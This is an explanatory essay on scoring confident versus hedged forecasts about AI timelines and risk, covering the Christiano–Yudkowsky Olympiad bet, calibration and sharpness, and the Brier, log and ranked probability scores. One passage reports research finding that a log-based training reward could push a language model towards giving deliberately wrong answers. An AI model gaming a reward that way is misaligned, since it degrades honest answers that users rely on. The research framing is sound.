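# Scoring confident and hedged forecasts in debates about AI timelines and risk

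## What is being scored, and why confidence is disputed

Some people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are nearly certain, while others give wide ranges or no numbers at all. Researchers have argued for years about how much credit each deserves once the outcomes are known. In an exchange that began in November 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, gave at least 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and people still disagree about how much credit Yudkowsky deserves.

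In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano promised Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won a gold medal. On one natural reading, this means an observer should double the weight they give to Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. A commenter on the post thought doubling was far too strong because neither man had spent much effort on the question. After Google's and OpenAI's systems won gold, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the result was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper, and neither system solved it.

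### The claims and the people

The Olympiad was a proxy for larger questions. AI forecasters argue about when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They also argue about how fast AI will improve after that, which they call "takeoff", and how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, up to human extinction.

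The dispute over takeoff speed is the oldest of these. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few hours to a few years. The extreme version, in which one AI improves itself to far beyond everyone else within weeks or hours, is called "foom".

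Christiano later took up the gradual side and made it testable in principle by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test early because he also expects steady growth, but ending in sudden death. Alexander writes that the two predicted worlds "look the same until you are dead." After their direct debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky took three months to find an empirical question they disagreed on, which was about the Olympiad.

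The other recurring name is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments and co-wrote the book *Superforecasting*. Much of the vocabulary people now use to judge AI forecasters comes from the research tradition he works in.

### What resolution requires

A forecast is a statement about a future event. If it includes a probability from 0 to 100%, that number is called the forecast probability, or credence. The forecast can be scored only after someone rules on whether the event happened, using criteria the parties set beforehand. This ruling is called the resolution.

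Setting precise criteria is hard. *Question Writing*, a guide from the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks question writers to state exact units, dates and time zones. It also asks them to apply Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", under which a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Many serious questions fail this test. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide.

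If a word like "restaurant" can ruin a bet, so can "general intelligence". Even the Olympiad question needed revision. The official challenge required developers to publish the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a silly obstacle, so he restated his forecast to cover only technical capability.

The outcome of one event does not show whether the probability assigned to it was right. An online prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health-care law. The court upheld it, and a prominent *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. The extract from *Superforecasting* in Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* rejects that verdict, because the market had also given a 25% chance that the law would survive. The same reasoning applies to Christiano's 8%. About one in twelve of the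 events to which a perfectly reliable forecaster gives an 8% chance will happen, and the Olympiad gold may have been one of them.

### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters have to be judged over many forecasts, on the separate qualities of calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. Sharpness is how far the forecasts lie from an uninformative spread, regardless of the outcomes.

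Anna, Ben and Carl each forecast the chance of rain on 200 days, 60 of which turn out wet. Anna says 30% every morning. Ben says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. He says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15 of them. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Anna only repeats the base rate, the long-run frequency of rain, so her forecast can't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. Carl has the same information as Ben but rounds Ben's 90% up to 100% and his 10% down to 0%. Carl's forecasts are the sharpest of the three, but they are badly calibrated, because it stays dry on 5 of the days he gave 100% and rains on 15 of the days he gave 0%.

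Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend ranking forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Under this rule, among forecasters whose probabilities match how often events occur, the best is the one who makes the most confident forecasts. They chose this rule because calibration alone is a weak test, as they showed with a simulation.

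In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number μ, which represents the current state of the weather, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues this second distribution as its forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The usual calibration check records, for each round, the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes below the actual one. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

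Both forecasters pass, yet the climatological forecaster's 90% range is about 4.7 units wide, compared with 3.3 for the ideal forecaster. Worse, a forecaster who hands each round at random to one of three biased students also looks almost perfect, because the students' errors cancel in the total. One student aims too high, another aims too low, and the third spreads the forecast too widely.

Someone who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival thinly over a century might be well calibrated in the way Anna is. A forecaster who names a five-year window gives far more information, provided that the windows they name tend to be right. AGI will arrive at most once, so its arrival alone can't show whether they do. Even on ordinary questions, evidence builds slowly. If one forecaster gives 60% and another 70% to the same set of events, about 90 questions must resolve before the ten-point gap between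 them equals two standard errors.

### Two practices called hedging

Critics use "hedging" for two different practices. One is making a numerically hedged forecast, for example giving AGI a 30% chance before 2035, 40% between 2035 and 2060, and 30% later or never. Such a forecast can be given a definite score whatever happens. The other is making a vague claim, such as that AI could transform society sooner than many expect, where no outcome would force its author to admit a mistake.

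Vague forecasts can sound bold. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, a master class published by Edge in 2015, Tetlock observed that high-status pundits have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Listeners may well think such a pundit brave and a forecaster who gives percentages timid, even though only the forecaster has risked being shown to be inaccurate.

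Readers also disagree about what hedging words mean. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, an adviser's assessment gave the plan a "fair chance". *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which people translated that phrase into anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The American intelligence official Sherman Kent found similar disagreement among professionals. He asked analysts what odds they had in mind for an invasion discussed in their own joint estimate. According to the Wharton extract, their answers ran from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the same wording. Kent then proposed a chart that tied each phrase to a range of numbers.

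*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) notes that researchers normally demand clearly described events and numerical probabilities, while most published forecasts supply neither. The partial remedy named in the title is to have readers infer a probability from the text and to score that. This works for measuring what readers understood, but it is less reliable for measuring what the author believed, since interpretations of "fair chance" span sixty percentage points.

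Some people avoid numbers on principle. Yudkowsky has written that he held back from turning his intuitions about AGI dates into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". His reason may be sincere and even correct, but it still leaves outsiders without a forecast they can score.

### Confident and bold

"Confident" is ambiguous too. It can describe a probability close to 0% or 100%, or one far from most people's estimates or the base rate. "Bold" is a better word for the second meaning, which leaves "confident" for the first.

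A forecast can seem confident because its probability is close to 0% or 100%, or because the forecast itself is surprising, and these two senses often conflict. For example, someone who gives an unknown start-up a 1% chance of becoming the world's most valuable company within five years is 99% sure that it won't, yet few people would call the forecast rash. A 50% forecast would express as much doubt as a yes-or-no question allows, but almost everyone would find it astonishing. The same problem arises in arguments about extinction from AI. A person who puts the risk at 1% accuses someone who puts it at 50% of overconfidence, and is told that 99% certainty of survival is the more confident position. Each is correct in the sense of "confident" that they are using.

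How bold a forecast is also depends on the crowd it is compared with. Christiano's 8% was the more confident of the two Olympiad forecasts, since it meant a 92% chance against. Yudkowsky's 16% chance by 2025 looks bold compared with a series that Mowshowitz reproduces, in which the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 as of July 2021. But a commenter under Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, which would make Christiano the outlier. Christiano conceded that this made him uneasy about the bet, and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position.

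Base rates are no more reliable when the event has no precedent. AI may resemble the Industrial Revolution, which was slow, or the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to city-destroying in a day, and the choice of comparison largely determines which forecast looks bold. Alexander borrows the phrase "reference class tennis" for trading such comparisons, and finds that both Yudkowsky and Christiano do it.

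### What the bold forecaster deserves

Many people feel that a forecaster who committed early to an unlikely prediction and was right deserves more credit than one who hedged. This is reasonable. If one person gives an event 50% while everyone else gives it 1%, and it happens, that person gave the outcome fifty times as much probability as the others did. If it doesn't happen, the others gave the outcome only about twice as much. A forecaster who always matches the consensus adds no new information, even if well calibrated. Alexander applied a mild form of this reasoning before the Olympiad result, saying that if an AI won, readers should "update a little towards Eliezer".

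The opposing intuition is that bold forecasters are usually wrong, and that people remember them only when they are right. If a hundred pundits each predict a different event that has a 5% chance of happening, about five will be right by luck, and an audience that later hears only from those five will mistake their luck for foresight. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022) imagines a financial pundit who always warns of trouble, never names a date, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 would give forecasters prestige only for forecasts that they registered in advance, worded clearly, expressed in numbers and made often enough to rule out a fluke. Jotto999's target was Yudkowsky, who had said he came off better than Hanson in their debate, though Jotto999 also praised him for the bets he had made.

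These intuitions conflict less than they seem to. The case for boldness compares two forecasts of the same event, while the case against it concerns which events people choose to discuss, and both critics and admirers of bold forecasters have trouble choosing representative ones. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collected old predictions that made Yudkowsky's record look worse than Garfinkel had realised. Garfinkel later explained that the examples came from general reading of old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and accepted that this affected how representative they were. Such a reader will find more misses by a prolific writer than by a cautious one. Only a full list of forecasts, fixed before the outcomes, would avoid this problem, and a reviewer of Jotto999's post remarked that relatively few people in the community around Yudkowsky have a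 significant one.

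## What scoring rules say about extreme probabilities

Scoring someone's forecasts requires a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a number. Most researchers use either the Brier score or the log score. Under both, forecasters expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalise a confident mistake, which can decide who ranks higher.

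Suppose A gives an event a 99% chance and B gives it 70%. A's forecast is better if the event happens, and B's is better if it doesn't. To rank them over many such events, an observer has to decide how many of A's successes make up for one failure.

### Two rules that reward honesty

The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He called the resulting misreports "hedging", by which he did not mean honestly spreading probability over several outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, his remedy was the score

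(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Brier added the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

To see why this encourages honesty, let q be the chance the forecaster really believes. The expected score from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

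The report doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the honest report is best. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Brier wrote that a forecaster who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". In 85 rain forecasts that he tabulated, it rained on only half the occasions to which his colleagues had given a probability of 80% or more.

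The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the rule back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Their review, which a journal published in 2007, is the standard account of the subject. The expected log score is

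q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

As p rises, the expected log score changes at a rate proportional to (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score is therefore highest at p = q, so the log score is also proper.

Infinitely many other rules are proper. Leonard Savage described how to build them in 1971, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the construction with a picture. It starts with any curve from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout. When a forecaster reports p, we take the straight line that touches the curve at p. The forecaster's score is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes q, the expected score is the height of the line at q. Since the line lies below the curve everywhere except where the two touch, the forecaster gets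 the highest expected score by reporting q. The curve p² − p produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) produces the log score.

### Why closeness is a bad measure

A simpler rule would penalise forecasters by the plain distance between probability and outcome, so that 70% costs 0.30 if the event happens and 0.70 if it doesn't. This is the linear, or absolute-error, score. Its expected value is

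q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not should say 100%, and anyone who believes the opposite should say 0%. B, who believes 70%, expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a scoring rule can reward forecasts that are more extreme than the true probability. If the score is simply the probability given to what happened, a forecaster who gives a six its true chance of about 17% earns an average of 0.72, while one who says 5% earns an average of 0.80.

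Gneiting and Raftery compared scoring rules on 16,015 records of two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The spread among the runs was too small, and actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as it implied. Gneiting and Raftery then found the spread that gave the best average score under each rule. It was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the original under four proper rules, but 0.05 times the original under the linear score, which is improper. Choosing the spread by the linear score would have made forecasts that were already overconfident twenty times narrower.

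People who informally judge a forecaster by how close each number came to the outcome are using the linear score. Under that score, A has a better expected score than B whenever the event is more likely than not, even if its true chance is 55%.

### How often A has to be right

The table shows how much A gains or loses relative to B under each rule, and how likely the event must be for A to score better than B on average.

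| Rule | A's gain if it happens | A's loss if it doesn't | Chance at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, in bits | 0.50 | 4.91 | 91% |
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| Linear | 0.29 | 0.29 | 50% |

Suppose A gives each of a set of events a 99% chance and B gives each 70%. A can score better than B even if fewer than 99% of the events happen. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for error is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, so A has the better expected score if the true chance is above 84.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The log score depends on the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the actual outcome. When an event doesn't happen, B had given that outcome thirty times as much probability as A had (30% against 1%), and A needs about ten events that do happen to make up the difference.

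The choice of rule can therefore change which forecaster wins. If A and B make these forecasts for ten events and nine happen, A's total Brier score is 0.98 and B's is 1.30, so A wins. Under the log score, B wins by 0.41 bits.

MacKay explains the difference by how sharply each rule's curve bends. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so an error of a given size adds the same expected penalty at every probability. The log curve bends increasingly sharply towards 0% and 100%. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 and a forecaster says one in a million. That error adds 0.000001 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as saying 50.1% about a fair coin. Under the log score, the error about the disaster adds roughly 3,000 times as much as the error about the coin.

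Both treatments are defensible, because people use probabilities for different decisions. A flood barrier that costs 1% of the damage it would prevent is worth building if the chance of a flood exceeds 1%, so a forecasting error matters to the buyer when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of 1%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows how a proper score adds up the losses from decisions at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. Someone deciding whether a small risk of extinction justifies an expensive precaution has a low threshold, and so has reason to prefer the log score.

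*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on choosing a scoring rule "very sparse" and observes that most people use one of a few familiar rules. Those who give reasons for their choice usually mention extreme probabilities. Metaculus uses the log score because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that the Brier score puts too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

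### When a forecast of 0% is wrong

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which no number of later successes can offset. By contrast, the worst possible Brier score is 1. Metaculus' FAQ shows how the log score's penalty grows as forecasts approach certainty. With the natural logarithms it uses, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

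The case for an unlimited penalty is that someone who gives an event a 0% chance should be willing to bet any amount, at any odds, that it won't happen. MacKay compares the penalty to the fate of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. Statisticians who accept "Cromwell's rule" avoid 0% and 100% because they believe they should always allow for being mistaken.

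The case against the log score is that one error can outweigh a thousand good forecasts, and the error may be the arbiter's rather than the forecaster's. If an arbiter resolves one question in 500 wrongly, someone who could see the future should still report no more than 99.8%. The log score would then measure caution about arbiters as well as knowledge of events. The arbiter's error rate may be much higher in AI forecasting, where people argue over what counts as general intelligence.

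A heavy penalty can also interfere with other goals. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies how to train language models to answer correctly and state their confidence honestly, using a reward that adds a bonus for correctness to a proper score. With a bonus of 1 and a natural logarithmic score, a certainly wrong answer given 0% confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 27% chance of being right, honestly stated at 27%, earns an expected −0.31. Training could therefore push a model towards deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier score, the expected reward always rises with the chance of being correct.

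The usual compromise is clipping, or limiting how extreme a forecast can be. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. On its Baseline scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100, the worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is −897. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that forecasters under such limits do best by reporting their true belief, or the nearest permitted value if their belief lies outside the range. Forecasters therefore still have an incentive to be honest within the range, but clipping discards information about beliefs outside it. Someone who puts a risk at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at one in a million will both enter 0.1%.

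A nearly identical fix gives forecasters a reason to lie. *AlphaBet* (2026) considers a scorer who accepts any report but treats a probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance then gets a better expected score by reporting 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster gets a perfect score, and if it does, the floor limits the penalty. Reporting 0% is the best strategy whenever the forecaster believes the chance is below about 0.27%.

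*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a log score clipped at one in a million, the Brier score, and a third proper score that also has a finite maximum penalty. If one forecaster leads on all three, there is no need to decide which score is best.

### What the Brier score says about confidence

An average Brier score mixes the difficulty of the questions with two qualities of the forecaster. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To apply his method, group together all events to which the forecaster gave the same probability, and compare each group's frequency with the overall frequency f. Then

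average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends only on the events. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and f, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability given to each group and the group's frequency. Both averages weight each group by its number of events. Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a term also used for the unrelated ruling on whether an event happened.

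Of the rain forecasters, Anna always said 30%, Ben said 90% on 50 days and 10% on the other 150, and Carl rounded Ben's numbers to 100% and 0%. A fourth forecaster, Dora, sorted the days as Ben did but gave the two groups less extreme probabilities of 60% and 25%. The log penalty is the log score with its minus sign removed, so lower is better in the last two columns.

| | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score | Log penalty, bits a day |
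|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Carl | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | infinite |
| Dora | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Carl's certainty does not improve his discrimination, because he sorted the days exactly as Ben did. Greater confidence can improve a Brier score only by bringing the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, as it would if Dora moved to Ben's numbers. Making the probabilities more extreme than those frequencies worsens the score.

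Whether overconfidence is a worse fault than underconfidence depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, Carl loses less by overstating than Dora does by understating, and both beat Anna by a wide margin. Under the log score, Carl does worse than both Dora and Anna. Even if a scorer clips his forecasts to 99.9% and 0.1%, his penalty is 1.00 bits a day, about the same as if he said 50% every morning. People who think an overconfident expert with real insight is still worth listening to can cite the Brier scores, and those who think such an expert is dangerous can cite the log scores.

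Murphy's method needs many events in each group. If a forecaster never uses the same probability twice, every group's frequency is 0% or 100%, and discrimination looks perfect. The method also shows why average scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, but shows no skill in either place. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparisons only when forecasters faced exactly the same situations, and people who write about AI seldom do.

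### Adding up the evidence

When events are independent, the probability a forecaster gave to a whole series of outcomes is the product of the probabilities given to each. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log score is the logarithm of that joint probability, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore

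log(A's probability for everything that happened ÷ B's probability for the same things).

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, an observer should multiply the relative weight they give to the two forecasters by this ratio. Gneiting and Raftery note that Good called the ratio's logarithm the "weight of evidence".

If A says 99% and B says 70% about ten events and all ten happen, A outscores B by 5 bits, and an observer who began by trusting them equally should now favour A by 32 to 1. If only nine happen, B leads by 0.41 bits, because A loses slightly more to B on the one failure than it gains on the nine successes, and the observer should favour B by only about 1.3 to 1.

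The same figures apply to betting. MacKay shows that if a bookmaker sets odds that match their own probabilities and a gambler bets to maximise long-run growth, each bet multiplies the gambler's bank by the likelihood ratio. With B as the bookmaker, A would multiply the bank by 1.41 each time the event happened and keep a thirtieth of it each time it didn't.

The log score already rewards justified boldness and penalizes unjustified confidence. A forecaster who gives 50% to something that everyone else puts at 1% scores 5.6 bits more than they do if it happens. An audience that adds a bonus for courage counts the same evidence twice. The bonus would also stop the rule from being proper. Suppose listeners measure credit against a coin toss and count every success double. B, who still believes 70%, then does best by saying 82%, or 54% if listeners double failures instead.

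When events are related, ten successful forecasts may be little more evidence than one. For example, ten questions about AI benchmarks may all depend on whether progress continues at its recent pace. The sum still works if forecasters revise each probability in light of the earlier outcomes. If they fixed all ten probabilities at the start, the observer needs the probability they gave to the whole combination of outcomes, which few people state.

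The logarithmic score reveals overconfidence faster than excessive caution. Suppose A gives each of a set of events a 99% chance and B gives each 70%. If the events happen 99% of the time, A outscores B by an average of 0.45 bits per question, but if they happen 70% of the time, B outscores A by 1.12 bits. The average difference in Brier scores is 0.084 in both cases. Luck remains important under any rule. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions whose true chance is close to 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

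### Scoring dates

Forecasts of AGI usually concern a date, so the question has many possible answers instead of two. The Brier score then also depends on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen, while the log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match. One forecaster had given a Brazilian win, a draw and a loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better log score because they gave the win more probability, but the first has the better Brier score because they divided the rest more evenly.

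For dates on a continuous scale, the probability of any exact moment is zero, so the log score uses the probability density, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at the date when the event occurs. The height depends on whether the scale is in months or years, but the units cancel when you subtract one forecaster's score from another's.

Two forecasters, N and W, predict before 2027 when AGI will arrive. N's narrow forecast gives 40% to 2027, 40% to 2028 and 20% to later years. W's wide forecast gives 5% to each year from 2027 to 2046. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, N gave that year eight times as much probability as W did, and scores 3 bits higher. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, W scores 2.2 bits higher, having given that outcome 90% to N's 20%. N therefore scores better on average if the chance of arrival in those two years exceeds 42%. Since N put that chance at 80%,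 N could be badly overconfident and still give a better forecast than W.

The log score, though, gives N no credit for a near miss. Suppose N spreads the remaining 20% evenly over 2029–46. W then outscores N by the same 2.2 bits whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2046. Many people would object that N was nearly right in the first case and far off in the second.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. It treats a date forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the event will have happened by each moment t, and adds up their Brier scores:

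CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt.

F(t) is the stated probability of arrival by time t, and the second term is 0 before the actual arrival date T and 1 from then on. The ranked probability score does the same for ordered categories such as calendar years. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that this score penalises probability placed far from the true category more heavily than probability placed next to it. Both scores are proper, and lower scores are better.

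| Year of arrival | Log score favours | N's ranked score, in years | W's ranked score, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | N by 3.0 bits | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 2029 | W by 2.2 bits | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 2032 | W by 2.2 bits | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2035 | W by 2.2 bits | 5.1 | 1.8 |

By the ranked score, N stays ahead for any arrival up to 2031, three years after the period N thought most likely. The ranked score also gives a finite penalty to someone who names a single year with complete certainty and is wrong. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS of such a forecast is the size of its error, so a person who said 2030 scores 3 if the event comes in 2033, whereas their log score would be infinitely bad.

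Statisticians disagree about whether a score should reflect how far a forecast was from the truth. José-Miguel Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the truth should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and cite atmospheric scientists who want scores to reflect distance. When Metaculus surveyed its users, their preferences were fairly evenly split, and the site kept the log score. Distance matters for planning, since a government that prepared for AGI in 2028 would lose little if it came in 2029. The log score has an advantage for judging whose theory of AI progress is better, because differences in log score are likelihood ratios. Differences in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which does reflect distance, are not, and they change if someone measures time on a different scale, such as the logarithm of the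 years remaining.

The log score and the CRPS differ on whether it is worse for a forecast to be too narrow or too wide. Suppose the best available forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years. Under the log score, a forecaster with the right central date who states five years loses an average of 1.16 bits, and one who states twenty loses 0.46. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast loses 0.46 years and the wide one 0.92. Buchweitz and Romano (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that such unequal penalties are common among proper rules. They add that hedging becomes possible when conditions change between the past and the forecast period. A forecaster who fears such a change and expects to be judged by the log score has reason to err on the wide side.

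Density forecasts also create a technical problem when an event can fall only on certain dates, because a forecaster can get an enormous log score by putting tall, thin spikes on those dates. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Metaculus limits how sharp its curves can be and adds a small uniform density everywhere, so that a miss never receives an infinitely bad score. Metaculus treats probability beyond the end of a question's range as a yes-or-no forecast that the event will fall outside that range.

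### Events that are still pending

Forecasts of AGI's date can be scored before AGI arrives. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such cases "right-censored". If the event has happened, their version of the log score uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If it hasn't, the score uses the probability the forecaster gave to its happening after the scoring date. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) both prove that this rule is proper under suitable conditions. W's 2.2 bits at the end of 2028 come from this rule.

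Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, generalise the idea. They reduce each forecast to what an observer could have seen by the scoring date, merging all later dates into a single outcome, "not yet", and then apply an ordinary proper score. For the CRPS, this means adding up the squared gaps only as far as the scoring date. At the end of 2028, with no AGI, N's ranked score would be 0.80 and W's 0.01. W could still lose this lead if AGI arrived in 2029, because W would keep accumulating penalties for doubt. Under the log score, W would keep the full 2.2-bit lead, since N and W divide probability among the years after 2028 in the same proportions.

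*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* shows that several scores commonly used for censored data, including a version of the CRPS, can rank a false forecast above the true one. Leaving out pending cases is worse. Suppose N and W made the same kind of forecast for a hundred different technologies, and an observer at the end of 2028 scored only those that had arrived. N would gain 3 bits on each of those, even if ninety-five of the hundred had not arrived. An observer who scored only the failures would make the opposite mistake.

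The scoring date also has to be independent of the event, which it isn't if a critic waits for an embarrassing moment to grade a rival. Metaculus addresses a related problem with questions such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. The site averages each forecaster's score over the question's full planned life and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. Without those zeros, early forecasts would carry extra weight whenever the answer was "yes", and people could score better by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

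None of these methods can extract evidence about future dates. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores identify a forecast only over the observed period. If one person expects AGI in 2040 and another thinks it will never arrive, but both gave the same probabilities for every year to 2028, they will have identical scores at the end of 2028.

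## How contests and audiences reward overstatement

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Many want first place in a contest, a reputation for insight, or an audience. Each of these aims can give them a reason to report a probability they don't believe, often one too close to 0% or 100%.

### Beating an honest rival

Suppose a contest asks about several independent events, each with a true chance of 70%. An honest contestant says 70% every time, and a rival with the same knowledge says 100%. The contestant with the lower total Brier score wins.

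Let n be the number of questions and k the number of events that don't happen. The rival pays 1 for each event that doesn't happen and nothing for the others, so the rival's total is k. The honest contestant pays 0.49 for each event that doesn't happen and 0.09 for each that does, which comes to 0.09n + 0.40k. The rival therefore wins when

k < 0.09n + 0.40k, or k < 0.15n.

On one question, the rival wins if the event happens, which has a 70% chance. Over five questions, the rival wins only by missing none, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Over ten questions, the rival can miss one and still win, so the chance of winning is 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 15%.

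A milder exaggeration is more likely to outscore an honest forecast. The Brier score's break-even point is the midpoint of the two forecasts, so against an honest 70%, someone who says 75% needs just over 72.5% of the events to happen, while someone who says 100% needs just over 85%.

| Questions | Chance that 100% beats an honest 70% | Chance that 75% beats an honest 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
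| 5 | 17% | 53% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 42% |
| 50 | 1% | 33% |

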